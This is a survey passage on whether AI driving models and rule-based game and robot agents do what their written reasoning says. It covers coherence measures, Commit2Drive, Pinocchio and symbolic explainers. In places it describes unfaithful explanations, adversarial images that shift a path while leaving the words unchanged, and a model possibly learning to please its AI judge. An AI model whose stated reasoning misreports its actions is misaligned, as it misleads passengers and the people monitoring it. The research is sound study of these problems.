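In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) compared models' stated reasoning with their driving paths, in both steering and speed. Their dataset, KITScenes LongTail, has 1,000 unusual scenes, including road closures, accidents and bad weather. They chose such scenes because in ordinary driving almost any explanation fits a path straight ahead at a steady speed.

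Each explanation contains four steering and acceleration actions. A small language model turns each one into a list of numbers, and a program assigns it to the standard action with the most similar numbers. Another program identifies the actions in the planned path. A scene counts as fully coherent if all four stated actions match those in the path. The share of fully coherent scenes ranged from 3% to 50% across ten models.

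The table covers the four models built for driving. Path scores run from 0 for a crash to 10 for driving like an expert. A safe path that ignores the navigation instruction gets about 4.

| Model | Fully coherent scenes | Matching actions | Score for the planned path | Score for carrying out the words | Score without the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OneVL | 39% | 77% | 3.91 | 4.42 | 3.85 |
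| AutoVLA | 29% | 59% | 3.13 | 3.90 | 3.30 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16% | 61% | 4.69 | 4.30 | 4.81 |
| Alpamayo 2 | 14% | 56% | 5.06 | 4.69 | 5.10 |

Full coherence is a strict standard because all four actions must match. If each had an independent 60% chance of matching, all four would match in only 13% of scenes. Some mismatches are also near misses. When Wagner and colleagues also accepted the second most similar standard action, Alpamayo 1.5's share of matching actions rose from 61% to 72%. Misreading by their program is unlikely to explain the rest, since it recognised reworded actions in English 99% of the time.

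These figures look worse than the consistency of 0.85 that NVIDIA reported, but NVIDIA tested a much smaller model on its own data and measured consistency with the same rule it had rewarded in training.

Wagner and colleagues also tested whether the stated actions or the model's own path was better when the two disagreed. They had a program carry out the stated actions using a simple model of how a car moves. Excluding ties, the stated actions scored higher in 86% of AutoVLA's disagreements, 46% of Alpamayo 1.5's and 38% of Alpamayo 2's. For eight of the ten models, carrying out the stated actions gave a better average score than the model's own path. The exceptions were the two Alpamayo models, whose own paths were already the best.

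From this, Wagner and colleagues conclude that written reasoning is more trustworthy for auditing than people commonly assume. Whether it is depends on what the auditor wants to know. AutoVLA's text may be good evidence that the network recognised a closed lane. But a passenger who reads that the car will slow down needs to know whether it will. If it doesn't, the text is wrong for that purpose, even if it describes a better plan than the one the car follows. If a program carried out the words, they would cause the movement, as in a compiled Rex circuit, but Alpamayo would drive worse.

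The last column of the table supports Manalu and colleagues' finding that the words have little influence. Removing the reasoning changed the scores by at most 0.16 points, and three of the four models did slightly better without it. When Wagner and colleagues increased the randomness of the Alpamayo models' writing until it was nonsense, the paths remained largely sensible. OneVL's text cannot affect its path, because the model derives its actions from internal activity computed before it writes.

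AutoVLA's path moved by about half a metre when Manalu and colleagues deleted its reasoning text, yet its score hardly changed in this study. The two results are compatible because a different path can be just as good. Both studies compared planned paths without letting other road users react to them, so neither measures how often a mismatch between reasons and actions would matter on the road.

Agents that act only in text can also fail to act on what they know, a problem called the knowing-doing gap. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied this gap in language models that played tic-tac-toe and chose repeatedly among options with uncertain rewards. Reinforcement learning on the models' own written reasoning narrowed the gap. These agents have no cameras or steering, so the difficulty of turning words into physical movement cannot be the gap's only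 cause.

### What the networks use to write and to move

Two studies from November 2026 looked for where a model's words and actions diverge. In *Say the Same, Act Differently*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first measured how much Alpamayo's explanations reveal about its paths. They gave another language model only the explanations and had it predict whether the car would stop within 6.4 seconds. It was right for 84.3% of 1,181 clips, compared with the 75.5% it would have got right by always predicting that the car would keep moving.

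Many explanations were so general that, even if true, they would not help a passenger predict whether the car was about to stop. The 1,181 clips had only 258 different explanations, and 37% of the clips shared theirs with a clip that had the opposite outcome. The most common explanation, about keeping a distance from the vehicle ahead, appeared in 245 clips, where the car's planned forward movement ranged from 10 to 208 metres.

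Feng and colleagues then examined the internal activity that Alpamayo uses for both its words and its path. This activity is a long list of numbers, and a small change to it can be described as a direction. They found one direction to which the path was especially sensitive, and two that most affected the probability of the words. The overlap would have been 100% if the path's direction were a combination of the two word directions. It averaged 1.9%, compared with 1% for a random direction.

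The activity can therefore change in a way that shifts the path but leaves the words the same. The researchers also showed that deliberately altered images can exploit this, and they recommend that safety monitors check the planned path itself. However, the overlap describes only very small changes, and two directions cannot represent every way an explanation might change. Even when the overlap is low, the words and path may usually agree, because in ordinary scenes the same image influences both.

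Palnitkar and Kurdydyk (2026), in *Says Left, Reaches Right*, tested whether this separation can also occur in G0.5, a robot model that, like AutoVLA, produces words and movements in a single stream. G0.5 writes a plan, such as reaching for a door handle with the right gripper, then produces a token that selects an arm and tokens that move it. They used the Jacobian lens, a method that estimates from a network's internal activity which words it is about to produce. They swapped the activity that the lens associated with "left" and "right" to try to change both the plan and the arm.

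The edit changed the side in 88% of the plans that named one. In the 35 cases where the robot had originally reached for something, the edit stopped 31% of the reaches but never made the other arm reach instead. Changing the word in the instruction redirected 29% of the 35 reaches, or about 10. Even a new instruction therefore had only weak control over which arm reached, though it clearly had more than the edited words did.

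G0.5's movements depended mainly on its 18 recurrent blocks, which carry forward a running memory of what came before, while the words of its plan depended mostly on its six attention blocks, which can look back at any earlier token. When Palnitkar and Kurdydyk forced the plan and the arm token to name the other arm, that arm reached in only 9% of cases. This rose to 60% when they also inserted the recurrent blocks' memory from an instruction naming the other arm, and to 17% when they inserted the attention blocks' memory instead.

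These results come from one model and a small number of reaches, and the researchers decoded the movements without running them on a robot. The cause of the separation between plan and movement is also unclear. When the researchers forced a plan on an ordinary language model with the same architecture, it followed the plan in 96% of cases, but its task was to write text. G0.5 cannot do that task, so the comparison does not show whether robot training weakened the link between plan and output or whether moving an arm makes that link harder to learn. Palnitkar and Kurdydyk suggest separating these possibilities by training the ordinary model to produce movements in G0.5's format.

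## Commit2Drive: training the action to follow the stated decision

The sentences that AutoVLA and ORION generated had little effect on the paths the models planned. *Commit2Drive* (Zhang, Shum and Breckon, November 2026) trains a driving model so that its speed depends on its stated decision. The training starts from MindDrive, an earlier model from the same group as ORION.

*MindDrive* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides the work between two "experts" that share one language model. The Decision Expert picks one of seven phrases about speed, such as "slow down" or "maintain moderate speed". The Action Expert produces a candidate plan for each phrase, and the car follows the plan for the chosen phrase. Fu and colleagues wrote that the simulated car would accurately execute any decision the Decision Expert chose.

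Zhang and colleagues found that the seven plans were nearly identical. Plans for phrases that name different decisions ended only half a metre apart on average. The training labels partly caused this, because MindDrive's phrase matched what the expert driver did over the next three seconds in only 40% of the labelled frames.

### A decision that a program can check

Commit2Drive keeps the two experts but has only four decisions: stop, slow down, keep speed and accelerate. Each has a target value, a distance for stopping and a final speed for the others, as in "slow down to 4 metres per second". The decisions cover only speed, and the navigation command determines the route along the road, as in MindDrive.

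A plan gives the car's position every half second for the next three seconds. A fixed rule assigns each plan a decision based on the car's current speed and its average speed in the plan's last half second. If that final speed is below 0.5 metres per second, the decision is "stop". Otherwise it is "slow down" if the car loses more than 1 metre per second, "accelerate" if it gains more than 1, and "keep speed" in all other cases.

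With this rule, the formula for the say-do gap is:

SD = (1/N) × Σ 1[Φ(aₜ) ≠ dₜ]

N is the number of frames, dₜ is the decision stated at frame t, aₜ is the plan made at that frame, and Φ is the reading rule. The bracket equals 1 for a mismatch and 0 for a match.

Suppose a car is travelling at 8 metres per second and plans speeds of 7.7, 7.4, 7.1, 6.8, 6.5 and 6.2 for the next six half-seconds. Its speed falls by 1.8 metres per second, so the plan counts as "slow down" under the rule. The table adds three more invented frames, with speeds in metres per second.

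| Frame | Current speed | Final planned speed | Stated decision | Decision read from the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 6.2 | Slow down | Slow down |
| 2 | 6.5 | 5.7 | Slow down | Keep speed |
| 3 | 5.9 | 5.6 | Keep speed | Keep speed |
| 4 | 3.0 | 0.2 | Stop | Stop |

One frame in four is a mismatch, so the say-do gap is 25%. In the second frame, the plan comes close to matching the decision. It slows the car, but by less than the rule requires.

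A program looks up the decision in a table with one learned entry per decision, adjusts the entry for the target value and the current speed, and passes the resulting code to the Action Expert. Unlike ORION's planning token, the code contains none of the language model's internal activity. But the Action Expert also computes its own internal activity from the camera images, so it could still plan from the images and ignore the code.

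### Why a planner can learn to ignore the decision

Recordings of expert driving contain one decision and one path for each scene. If the expert always stops at a red light, the planner can learn to brake whenever the image shows a red light, without using the stated decision to stop.

Zhang and colleagues prove that this shortcut is always available. Let P(x, c) be the path a planner produces for scene x and decision c, and let c*(x) be the expert's decision in that scene. A second planner, P′(x, c) = P(x, c*(x)), ignores the decision it receives and uses the expert's, which it infers from the scene. In the recordings, the decision it receives is always the expert's, so both planners produce the same paths and make the same errors. Training on those errors therefore does not favor a planner that uses the decision it receives. The recordings also contain no example of what to do when the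 decision is "stop" in a scene where the expert drove on.

Robots have the same problem with instructions. In *CAST*, Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025) give the example of an image of a chest of drawers, which nearly always comes with the instruction to open a drawer, so a robot can guess the task from the image. They argue that a robot will attend to an instruction only if it adds information about the action that the image doesn't provide. An instruction adds none when the recordings contain only one decision per scene. They used a vision-language model to write other instructions for the same images and generated matching movements, which doubled the robot's success rate at following instructions.

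Commit2Drive's training data similarly include a path for every admissible decision in a scene. A program keeps the expert's route but changes the speed along it. Suppose the expert drove on at a steady 8 metres per second. The formulas in *Commit2Drive* would then give these four plans:

| Decision | Speed after 3 seconds | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Keep speed (the expert's choice) | 8 m/s | 24 m |
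| Slow down | 5.6 m/s | 20 m |
| Accelerate | 9.5 m/s | 27 m |
| Stop | 0 m/s | 10 m |

The images are the same in all four cases, so a planner that ignores the decision can get at most one of them right.

The program leaves out an alternative if it would make the car hit another road user, assuming that everyone else moves as they did in the recording. It also leaves out decisions that would break red-light or stop-sign rules. An average of 2.7 decisions remain per frame, but 22.5% of frames have only one, so those frames give the planner no practice at choosing between decisions.

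Training without the alternative paths raised the say-do gap from 2% to 25%, so the plan still matched the stated decision in three quarters of frames. But when the researchers forced each possible decision in turn, the plan followed all of them in only 32% of frames, compared with 99% after the full training. Much of the agreement therefore came from the scene, which influenced both the decision and the plan, as in AutoVLA.

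A simpler approach is to reward the model when its path matches its stated decision, as NVIDIA did for Alpamayo. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *DriveMA* that with a reward for good paths alone, the decision and path were consistent 88.5% of the time, slightly less than before that stage of training. Adding a reward for consistency raised the figure to 98.8%. Because the model tries several answers for each scene, the planner gets some practice with different decisions, but only those the model already considers likely. Like Alpamayo's consistency score, the 98.8% measures how often the decision and path match, rather than faithfulness.

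### How closely the plan follows the decision

Zhang and colleagues tested both models on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in a driving simulator. They measured Commit2Drive's consistency on only ten of these routes, so the table also gives MindDrive's results for the same ten where available.

| Measure | MindDrive | MindDrive, same ten routes | Commit2Drive, ten routes |
|---|---|---|---|
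| Stated decision differs from the plan (say-do gap) | 83.5% | 80.1% | 1.8% |
| Stated decision differs from the motion that follows (say-execute gap) | 69.6% | 80.2% | 52.4% |

The choice of routes doesn't explain the difference in the say-do gap. Even the remaining 1.8% is partly due to how the gap was measured. The researchers assessed all plans over 2.5 seconds, the longest period that every model in their comparison covered, while Commit2Drive's decisions refer to 3 seconds. A plan that slows the car by 1.1 metres per second over 3 seconds may slow it by only 0.9 metres per second in the first 2.5 seconds, which counts as "keep speed" under the rule. Over the full 3 seconds, there were no mismatches in 1,769 frames.

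Changing the decision while keeping the images the same gives stronger evidence. On recorded scenes, Commit2Drive's plan followed a forced decision in at least 99% of frames for each of the four decisions, and the plans for different decisions ended 8.4 metres apart on average. MindDrive's plan followed a forced phrase in 27% to 30% of frames. So "the model decided to slow down" is a faithful explanation of why Commit2Drive's plan slows down. The tests don't show why the model made that decision, because they changed only the decision and not the facts that might have led to it.

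The 83.5% figure probably makes MindDrive look less coherent than it is, because the two models use different definitions of the words. MindDrive's labelling rule required a speed increase of more than 15% for "speed up". Under that rule, a plan to go from 10 to 11.2 metres per second counts as maintaining speed, but under Zhang's it counts as accelerating. MindDrive's most common conflict was between a phrase about maintaining speed and a plan that accelerated. Commit2Drive also had an advantage because its training rewarded agreement under the same rule that was later used to measure it. Neither point explains why MindDrive's seven plans ended so close together.

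Following its stated decisions did not make Commit2Drive drive worse. Its final version scored 78.5 out of 100 and completed 55.9% of routes successfully, compared with the 78.0 and 55.1% that Fu's group reported for MindDrive. When Zhang's group ran MindDrive on their own computer, it scored only 73.2. The consistency tests used a version from before the last stage of training. That stage changed how the model makes decisions but not how it carries them out.

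This result depended on improving the decisions too. When MindDrive's phrase and plan conflicted on recorded scenes, the phrase was wrong in 71% of cases and the plan in 13%. Making the car follow those phrases would have worsened its driving, much as happened when a program carried out Alpamayo's stated actions. Commit2Drive took each training decision from what the expert did over the next three seconds, so the decision and the path always matched under the rule.

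### Why the car still departs from what it stated

Commit2Drive's stated decision differed from the car's actual motion over the next 2.5 seconds in 52.4% of frames. This is mainly because the simulator requests a new plan 20 times a second, so the car doesn't carry out any plan in full. About 50 plans contribute to those 2.5 seconds of driving, and each can come with a new decision.

Training compares each decision only with the plan made at the same moment, so it does not require successive decisions to agree. Suppose the car is travelling at 8 metres per second behind a cyclist, and the model decides to slow to 6. Half a second later the cyclist turns off, the model decides to accelerate, and the car reaches 9.2. Each plan matched its own decision, but the car did not follow the first decision.

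The ideal gap isn't zero, because a good driver changes the decision when the cyclist leaves. Still, 52.4% is large. The agreement statistics in *Commit2Drive* imply that the gap would be about 64% if decisions and motion were unrelated but each decision and each type of motion occurred as often as before. A passenger who read "slow down" would therefore learn little about how the car would move in the next few seconds.

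An older driving model, SimLingo, produces a running commentary that predicts the car's behaviour better than Commit2Drive's stated decisions do, but has much less influence on the plan. *SimLingo* (2025) describes training the model on imagined alternative futures, each paired with an instruction. On the same ten routes, its commentary differed from the car's motion in only 19.4% of frames, although it differed from the model's own plan in 59.6%. When Zhang's group forced the commentary to state another decision, the plan followed it only 32% of the time, compared with at least 94% for instructions from outside, which the training had covered. The two models had different training data, so the comparison doesn't show which part of their design caused these differences.

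### Letting written rules make the decision

Because the planner receives only a code for the decision, the decision does not have to come from a language model. Zhang and colleagues added two handwritten rules without retraining anything. One sets the decision to stop or slow down at a red light, and the other sets it to stop if a collision is close. When neither applies, the decision comes from the language model.

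A rule took 5.4 milliseconds to issue a decision, compared with 35.5 for the language model. The total time per step fell only from 260 to 217 milliseconds, because processing the camera images takes most of that time. The simulator pauses during each step, but a real car at 50 km/h would travel 3.6 metres in 260 milliseconds.

The rules produced 7,375 decisions during one test, and the plan followed all but three. A shield, which checks the final action, could have caught those three. With the rules active, the driving score on the ten routes fell from 53.1 to 51.6. This difference may be due to chance, since repeated runs over all 220 routes typically vary by about one point, and ten routes should vary more. The test was meant to show that the planner can follow decisions from another source, not that these two rules are good.

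### When a consistent decision is wrong

Commit2Drive learns to follow its stated decisions, but nothing guarantees that it will, because no program corrects or rejects a plan that doesn't match the decision. The reading rule could detect every such plan while the car is driving, though the researchers did not use it that way.

Checking is harder when a model's explanations are free text. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) examined 150 explanations from Alpamayo 1.5 and judged a third of them unreliable, mostly because they described something that wasn't there. In one, the model proposed moving left to overtake, into the path of an oncoming car, and a planner trained to follow the stated decision would carry out that manoeuvre.

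The path did not match the explanation in 26 of the 100 cases with reliable explanations. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. A mismatch is therefore a useful warning, but a monitor that checked only for mismatches would miss the two unsafe paths that matched. Yu's group also built automatic monitors, which worked better when they received the path's position relative to the lane, because a car following a bend can otherwise appear to be changing lanes.

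Commit2Drive has some protection against bad decisions. A program turns the objects and traffic lights that the model detects into short sentences, and if these include a red light for the car's lane, the model can no longer choose "keep speed" or "accelerate". But if the model fails to detect the light, it can decide to accelerate and then do so. On two of the ten routes, Commit2Drive's plans matched its decisions in about 95% of frames, but the car still had one collision on each. MindDrive also had one collision on each, with many more mismatches.

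### Pinocchio: checking the reasons as well as the decision

In July 2026, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, had tried to make a driving model's whole explanation more faithful. Their model describes the scene, justifies a manoeuvre, names a decision for speed and one for steering, and then plans a path. They checked five links in this chain:

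1. The description matches the camera image.
2. The justification fits the description.
3. The decisions follow from the justification.
4. The path carries out the decisions.
5. The path does what the justification claims.

The last check can catch a path that fits a broad label such as "yield" but contradicts a specific claim, for example that the car will brake to a stop. The researchers used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge these links in 40,000 examples and trained a smaller model, Pinocchio, to predict its judgments. They then trained the driving model with a reward that combined Pinocchio's judgments with the accuracy of the path.

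The table shows results for about 20,000 scenes from Germany, where the researchers had collected none of the training data.

| Training | Average path error | Passed all five checks | Path matches decisions | Path matches justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 6.12 m | 27.7% | 60.1% | 43.2% |
| Reward for accurate paths | 4.17 m | 43.4% | 73.6% | 59.1% |
| Reward for reasoning like the expert examples | 4.28 m | 57.5% | 78.3% | 64.8% |
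| Reward for accurate paths and Pinocchio's verdicts | 4.32 m | 61.4% | 82.5% | 71.1% |

The model with the most accurate paths passed all the checks less than half the time. Rewarding accuracy improved its explanations, but Pinocchio improved them much more, with a path error about 4% larger. The researchers also compared 200 pairs of Alpamayo's outputs from before and after reinforcement learning, and found that the path often improved even where the explanation stayed the same or got worse.

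Gemini supplied both Pinocchio's training labels and the final scores, so the model may partly have learned to produce outputs that Gemini scores highly. Gemini's verdicts agreed with the majority of four human judges in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the link, which limits this concern. A more basic limitation, which Foutter and colleagues acknowledge, is that passing every check is necessary for faithfulness but doesn't prove it. Commit2Drive's forced decisions test faithfulness directly, but only for the step from decision to speed.

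Foutter's group also edited hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes to test whether the explanation and path would respond together to something new. The model trained with Pinocchio responded appropriately in both its reasoning and its path, for matching reasons, in five scenes (7.6%), compared with three (4.6%) for Alpamayo 1.5. Both models failed in over 90% of scenes, and the successes are too few to establish that one model is better.

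## Explicit symbolic behavioral models: one set of rules that acts and answers

Commit2Drive's planner had to learn to follow another component's decisions. Taking an agent's actions and answers from the same written rules is a more direct way to make them agree. Shindo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Explicit Behavioral Models with Adaptive Questions and World-Model Probes*, built such agents for Atari-style games and called the design an Explicit Symbolic Behavioral Model (ESBM). Unlike the decision trees that VIPER extracts from networks, ESBM's rules don't imitate another player. A language model proposes edits to the rules during training but does not choose moves during play.

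### From the screen to a move

An ESBM has four main parts:

- Predicates turn the positions of objects, and the agent's memory of earlier steps, into facts such as "oxygen is low".
- Weighted rules connect those facts to actions.
- Options are short routines, such as a rescue, that must end within a fixed number of steps.
- Mechanism memory stores predictions of what an action will change, including rewards and lost lives.

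At each step, the agent finds the rules whose conditions are all true and adds up their weights for each action or option they support. It then takes the action or option with the highest total. The table gives invented rules for Seaquest, a game in which a submarine with limited oxygen rescues divers and shoots enemies. In this example, all the rules' conditions are true.

| Condition | Action | Weight |
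|---|---|---|
| Oxygen is low | Go up | 5 |
| A shark is close and at the same depth | Go up | 2 |
| A shark is close and at the same depth | Fire | 4 |
| A diver is nearby on the right | Go right | 3 |

Going up scores 7, firing 4 and going right 3, so the submarine goes up. If a player asks why, a separate program called the answerer receives the question along with summaries of the rules, entries from the mechanism memory and excerpts from the game. It returns an answer and lists the entries that support it.

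Anyone can check the answer "because oxygen was low" by recalculating the scores. Without low oxygen, going up scores only 2, and the submarine fires instead. If only the shark is removed, going up scores 5 and the submarine still goes up, so the move depended on low oxygen rather than the shark.

### How questions and simulations select the edits

After each round of play, a program called the challenger looks for weaknesses in the current model, such as deaths, missed rewards and wrong predictions. It then writes questions about the game. An answer earns credit only if it is correct and the entries it cites support it.

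The challenger also tests the mechanism memory with branched simulations. It saves the game state and tries a sequence of moves from that point, once in the real game and once using only the memory's predictions. It then compares the resulting events, rewards, movements and lost lives. Some sequences contain moves the agent never made, so fitting the recorded games is not enough to pass.

The language model uses the failures to propose a small edit, such as a new condition for a rule. The system then compares the edited model with the current one on game score, answers, predictions of recorded play and predictions in branched simulations. By default, it keeps the edit if at least one of these improves by a set amount and none worsens by more than a set tolerance.

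For example, an edit might raise the accuracy of branched predictions from 0.50 to 0.56 but lower the game score from 8,000 to 7,950. If the required gain is 0.03 and the tolerated loss is 100 points, the system keeps the edit. The system compares each edit only with the latest version, so 20 such edits could lower the score by 1,000 points without any of them breaking the rule. The system can also keep an edit that repairs a confirmed error in the mechanism memory if the agent still plays acceptably.

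### How well ESBM plays and predicts

The table compares average game scores. PPO and DQN are standard methods for training neural networks by trial and error, and BlendRL combines a neural network with logical rules. EvoSymbol is a symbolic agent that also learns through edits, but its training uses only the game score.

| Agent | Kangaroo | Seaquest | King Kong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESBM | 104,010 | 11,716 | 2,726 |
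| EvoSymbol | 96,800 | 8,442 | 1,426 |
| PPO | 3,800 | 524 | 1,250 |
| DQN | 2,696 | 2,794 | 1,639 |
| BlendRL | 12,619 | 4,204 | 858 |

Only the first three agents played under the same conditions. The DQN and BlendRL scores for Kangaroo and Seaquest come from earlier publications that used a different protocol. ESBM also played a version of Kangaroo limited to the first level and without falling coconuts, so its large lead over those two methods is hard to interpret.

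The comparison with EvoSymbol is more informative, but it doesn't show whether the questions or the simulations helped. On Seaquest, ESBM's standard deviation of 3,715 points was larger than its lead of 3,274.

The next table gives results for answers and predictions, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Kangaroo | Seaquest | King Kong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers, correct and supported | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
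| Answers to counterfactual questions | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| ESBM's predictions in branched simulations | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| A decision tree's predictions in the same simulations | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

ESBM's predictions are much better than those of a decision tree trained on the same amount of data. But for King Kong, its counterfactual answers score 0.95 while its predictions score only 0.38. Some of this gap may arise because the questions and simulations cover different things. The simulations count only things that change, so correctly predicting that a ladder will stay where it is earns no credit. The questions are also easier to pass because a reference answer can rest on an accepted entry in ESBM's own mechanism memory, so a wrong entry could make a wrong answer count as correct.

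Explicit rules helped the agent adapt. When Shindo's group made the monkeys in Kangaroo faster, ESBM's score fell to 71% of its original level, then recovered to 94% after another 20,000 frames of play and editing. PPO's score fell to 54% and recovered to 66% with the same amount of play, although 20,000 frames is very little training for a neural network.

### How an answer can still miss the reason for a move

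Sharing a model does not guarantee faithful answers, because the rules that choose a move are separate from the mechanisms that predict its effects. In the Seaquest example, the memory might contain the correct prediction that going up takes the submarine out of the shark's path. The answerer could then say "it went up to avoid the shark", although the submarine would have gone up even if the shark had not been there.

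Shindo and colleagues did not test for this error. Their questions cover the game's layout, objects, mechanics, rewards and dangers, as well as good routes and counterfactual changes, but not which rule produced a particular move. The scores of 0.73 to 0.95 therefore measure how well the model supports answers about the game, not how faithfully it explains the agent's choices.

The two parts can also become inconsistent during training. Suppose an edit correctly adds to the mechanism memory that a certain fish is harmless, but leaves in place an old rule for fleeing from it. The system can keep the edit because it improves the answers without lowering the game score. A player who asks about the fish is then told that it is harmless, while the submarine still flees from it. Predicates can use facts from the mechanism memory, which would connect the two parts, but the design does not require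 every rule to do so.

Options can cause timing errors. If the submarine starts a rescue when a diver is nearby, the routine may continue for several steps after the condition that triggered it stops being true. An answerer that uses only the current facts would then miss the reason for the rescue, because it depends on the facts at the time the rescue started.

The agent could avoid these errors by recording the facts, active rules and scores each time it chooses an action or starts an option. The answerer could then remove facts one at a time and recalculate the choice, as in the Seaquest example. ESBM already records the selected rules during training, so this would be a small addition.

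### Kintsugi: recording the entries behind an action

*Kintsugi* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, May 2026), a related project, includes such a record by design. Its knowledge base contains predicates, goals, the effects of actions, rules for choosing actions and checks for failure. A program called the executor runs the knowledge base directly and records the entries it uses for each action. As in ESBM, a language model proposes edits between rounds of play and takes no part in choosing actions.

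One test used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. Here the executor checks the rules in order of priority and follows the first one whose conditions are all true. If the agent is holding a cup and standing at the closed cabinet where the cup belongs, the rule OpenGoalRecep makes it open the cabinet. The record contains that rule, so an engineer who sees the agent open the wrong cabinet knows where to look for the fault.

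The edits are evidence that the rules cause the behaviour. At one stage, the agent failed all 18 tasks that required examining an object under a lamp. Adding two rules made it succeed at all 18, and it still completed every task it had mastered before. Over three rounds, 13 new rules took the agent from no successes to success in all 134 games. The checks used these same games, so the perfect result does not show how the rules would handle new kinds of household task.

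Cao and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4o could use the finished knowledge base as well as the executor could. GPT-4o completed 39.5% of the ALFWorld games without the knowledge base, 50% with its contents in the prompt, and 97.8% with tools for looking up individual entries. The executor completed 100%. The results show that a language model can apply the right rules badly even when they are in its prompt. GPT-4o was choosing actions, not explaining them, but a system that answers questions by reading rules as text could make similar mistakes.

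Kintsugi's record may also leave out part of the reason for an action. The agent opens the cabinet only because no higher-priority rule applies, and a list of the entries used may not include the rules the agent passed over. Some of the recovery behaviour in ALFWorld is in the executor's code, outside the editable knowledge base. If that code determines an action, the record needs to identify the code as the source.

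### Robots that trace their answers through a logic program

Answer-set programming is an older way to plan and explain with the same rules. A solver takes a set of rules and finds collections of conclusions, called answer sets, that are consistent with every rule. The rules can use "not" to mean "there is no reason to believe". The ALoRS robot could have the rule "given a glass and water, pour unless there is reason to believe the glass is dirty". If the robot observed dirt, the solver would drop the conclusion to pour, which ordinary entailment does not allow.

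Mota, Sridharan and Leonardis, in *Integrated Commonsense Reasoning and Deep Learning for Transparent Decision Making in Robotics*, used this method for a Baxter robot that stacks objects on a table. In one example, the robot picks up a blue cube, and a person asks why. The program looks at the robot's later actions and finds that it also picked up a red cube. One of its rules forbids picking up an object that is below another. The red cube was below the blue one until the first action, so the robot answers that it had to pick up the red cube, which was below the blue one.

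Each fact in the program has a time step, so the robot can explain a past action using the facts it believed then. The ALoRS plan had suggested this kind of time index.

Mota and colleagues compared the facts in the robot's answers with those in reference answers they had prepared partly by hand. For "why" questions about real scenes, 95% of the facts the robot gave were in the reference answers, and it gave 95% of the facts they contained. These figures fell to 76% and 67% when the researchers withheld some of the rules the robot would otherwise have learned. When a planner and an explainer use the same rules, a rule missing from one is also missing from the other.

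If several chains of rules support an answer, the program picks one at random. Suppose the robot is holding an apple, a purple cube is under another block, and someone asks why the robot didn't pick up the cube. Either fact alone would have prevented the action. If the robot mentions only the block, the person may wrongly conclude that removing it would have been enough.

### Answering "why" by solving a different problem

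In *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, Merhout and Inclezan (July 2026) explain a choice by working out what would have happened without it. Their example program schedules hospital nurses under written policies, with a penalty for each policy it breaks. Ignoring a nurse's preference adds 3 points, and understaffing a shift adds 5 points plus one for each missing nurse. The solver looks for the schedule with the lowest total penalty.

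The penalties build on Tummala and Inclezan's *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (2025), which describes agents that can break a rule but incur a penalty for it. In its driving example, an agent gets 3 penalty points at each step where it fails to stop for pedestrians, and 1 to 3 points for speeding, depending on how far it exceeds the limit.

If a user asks why the nurse Zelda has 3 February off, the program forbids that day off and solves the problem again. The new schedule breaks the policy that Zelda's days off should start on a Saturday, so the program gives that policy as the reason. Because the solver minimises penalties and the original schedule broke no policy, this is good evidence of why the solver avoided the alternative.

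The method is less reliable when the solver runs out of time. Another question was why Howard, a nurse with no stated preferences, is not on the day shift on 8 February. The program stopped the solver after 5 seconds, before it had finished searching for the best alternative, and used the latest schedule it had found. In that schedule, another nurse, Yanni, works a night shift against her preference. According to the explanation, every schedule with Howard on the day shift would break a policy, but the solver had not established this. If Howard could work that shift in a schedule without penalties, the original choice was arbitrary and Yanni's preference does not explain it.

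The explanation adds only that other schedules might break different policies. Merhout and Inclezan showed both examples to 12 people. Nine found the explanation about Howard clear at once and the other three understood it after rereading, although five wanted more information. These ratings measure whether people understood the explanation, and the participants could not tell that the solver had stopped early.

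### Speed and results outside games

Logical search can be fast enough for a slow task. In *Complex Autonomous UAV Task Execution and Decision-Making With s(CASP)*, Kimbrell, Tudor and colleagues (2026) used an answer-set system to control a drone that inspected objects, sprayed garden beds and delivered packages in a simulated city. The solver works backwards from the question of what to do next and produces a proof for each action. This took 1.24 to 1.32 seconds on average, or 11% to 18% of the time needed to choose and carry out an action.

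A drone flying at 10 metres per second would travel about 12 or 13 metres while the solver worked. Kimbrell and colleagues acknowledge that the solver may be too slow for avoiding falling debris or a fast vehicle. The program normally looks for a legal action that helps with the task, but if no action is recommended, it selects from all the legal ones. In that case, the proof justifies the action but doesn't explain why the program chose it over the others, as happens in a Gapps circuit when several conditions are true.

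Rules without a search can be much faster. In *ADRD* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a language model wrote and revised a decision tree for driving on a simulated motorway. The finished tree runs by itself and takes less than a microsecond per command. A rival system that consulted a language model for every decision took 12 to 14 seconds each time, although the cars were supposed to make one decision a second.

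In the densest traffic, the tree drove safely for 13.6 seconds on average, compared with 10.1 for the language-model driver and 5.5 for PPO. All three times are short, so a readable policy can still drive poorly. It can also be tedious to read, as with one tree that Zeng's group generated for an aggressive driving style, which was 34 levels deep. Neither Shindo's nor Cao's group reports how long its agent takes to choose an action.

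Kintsugi also controlled simulated robot arms. It succeeded in 2,458 of 2,500 attempts across 50 tasks in one collection, and in 68 of 75 attempts in a harder one. Cao's group supplied the objects' states and the basic movement skills, so the knowledge base mainly chose which skill to use and when. Its record can explain why the arm started to grasp a nut, but not every joint movement during the grasp.

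### What the symbols leave out

All these agents need a reliable way to turn a scene into symbols. Kothawade, Khandelwal and colleagues (2021) wrote in *AUTO-DISCERN* that their logic-based driving decisions would always be correct if the model and its inputs were correct. On a real road, cameras and neural networks would have to supply many of those inputs. Kimbrell's drone avoided this problem because its simulator gave it perfect information. The Baxter used real cameras and misidentified about 15% of the spatial relations between objects.

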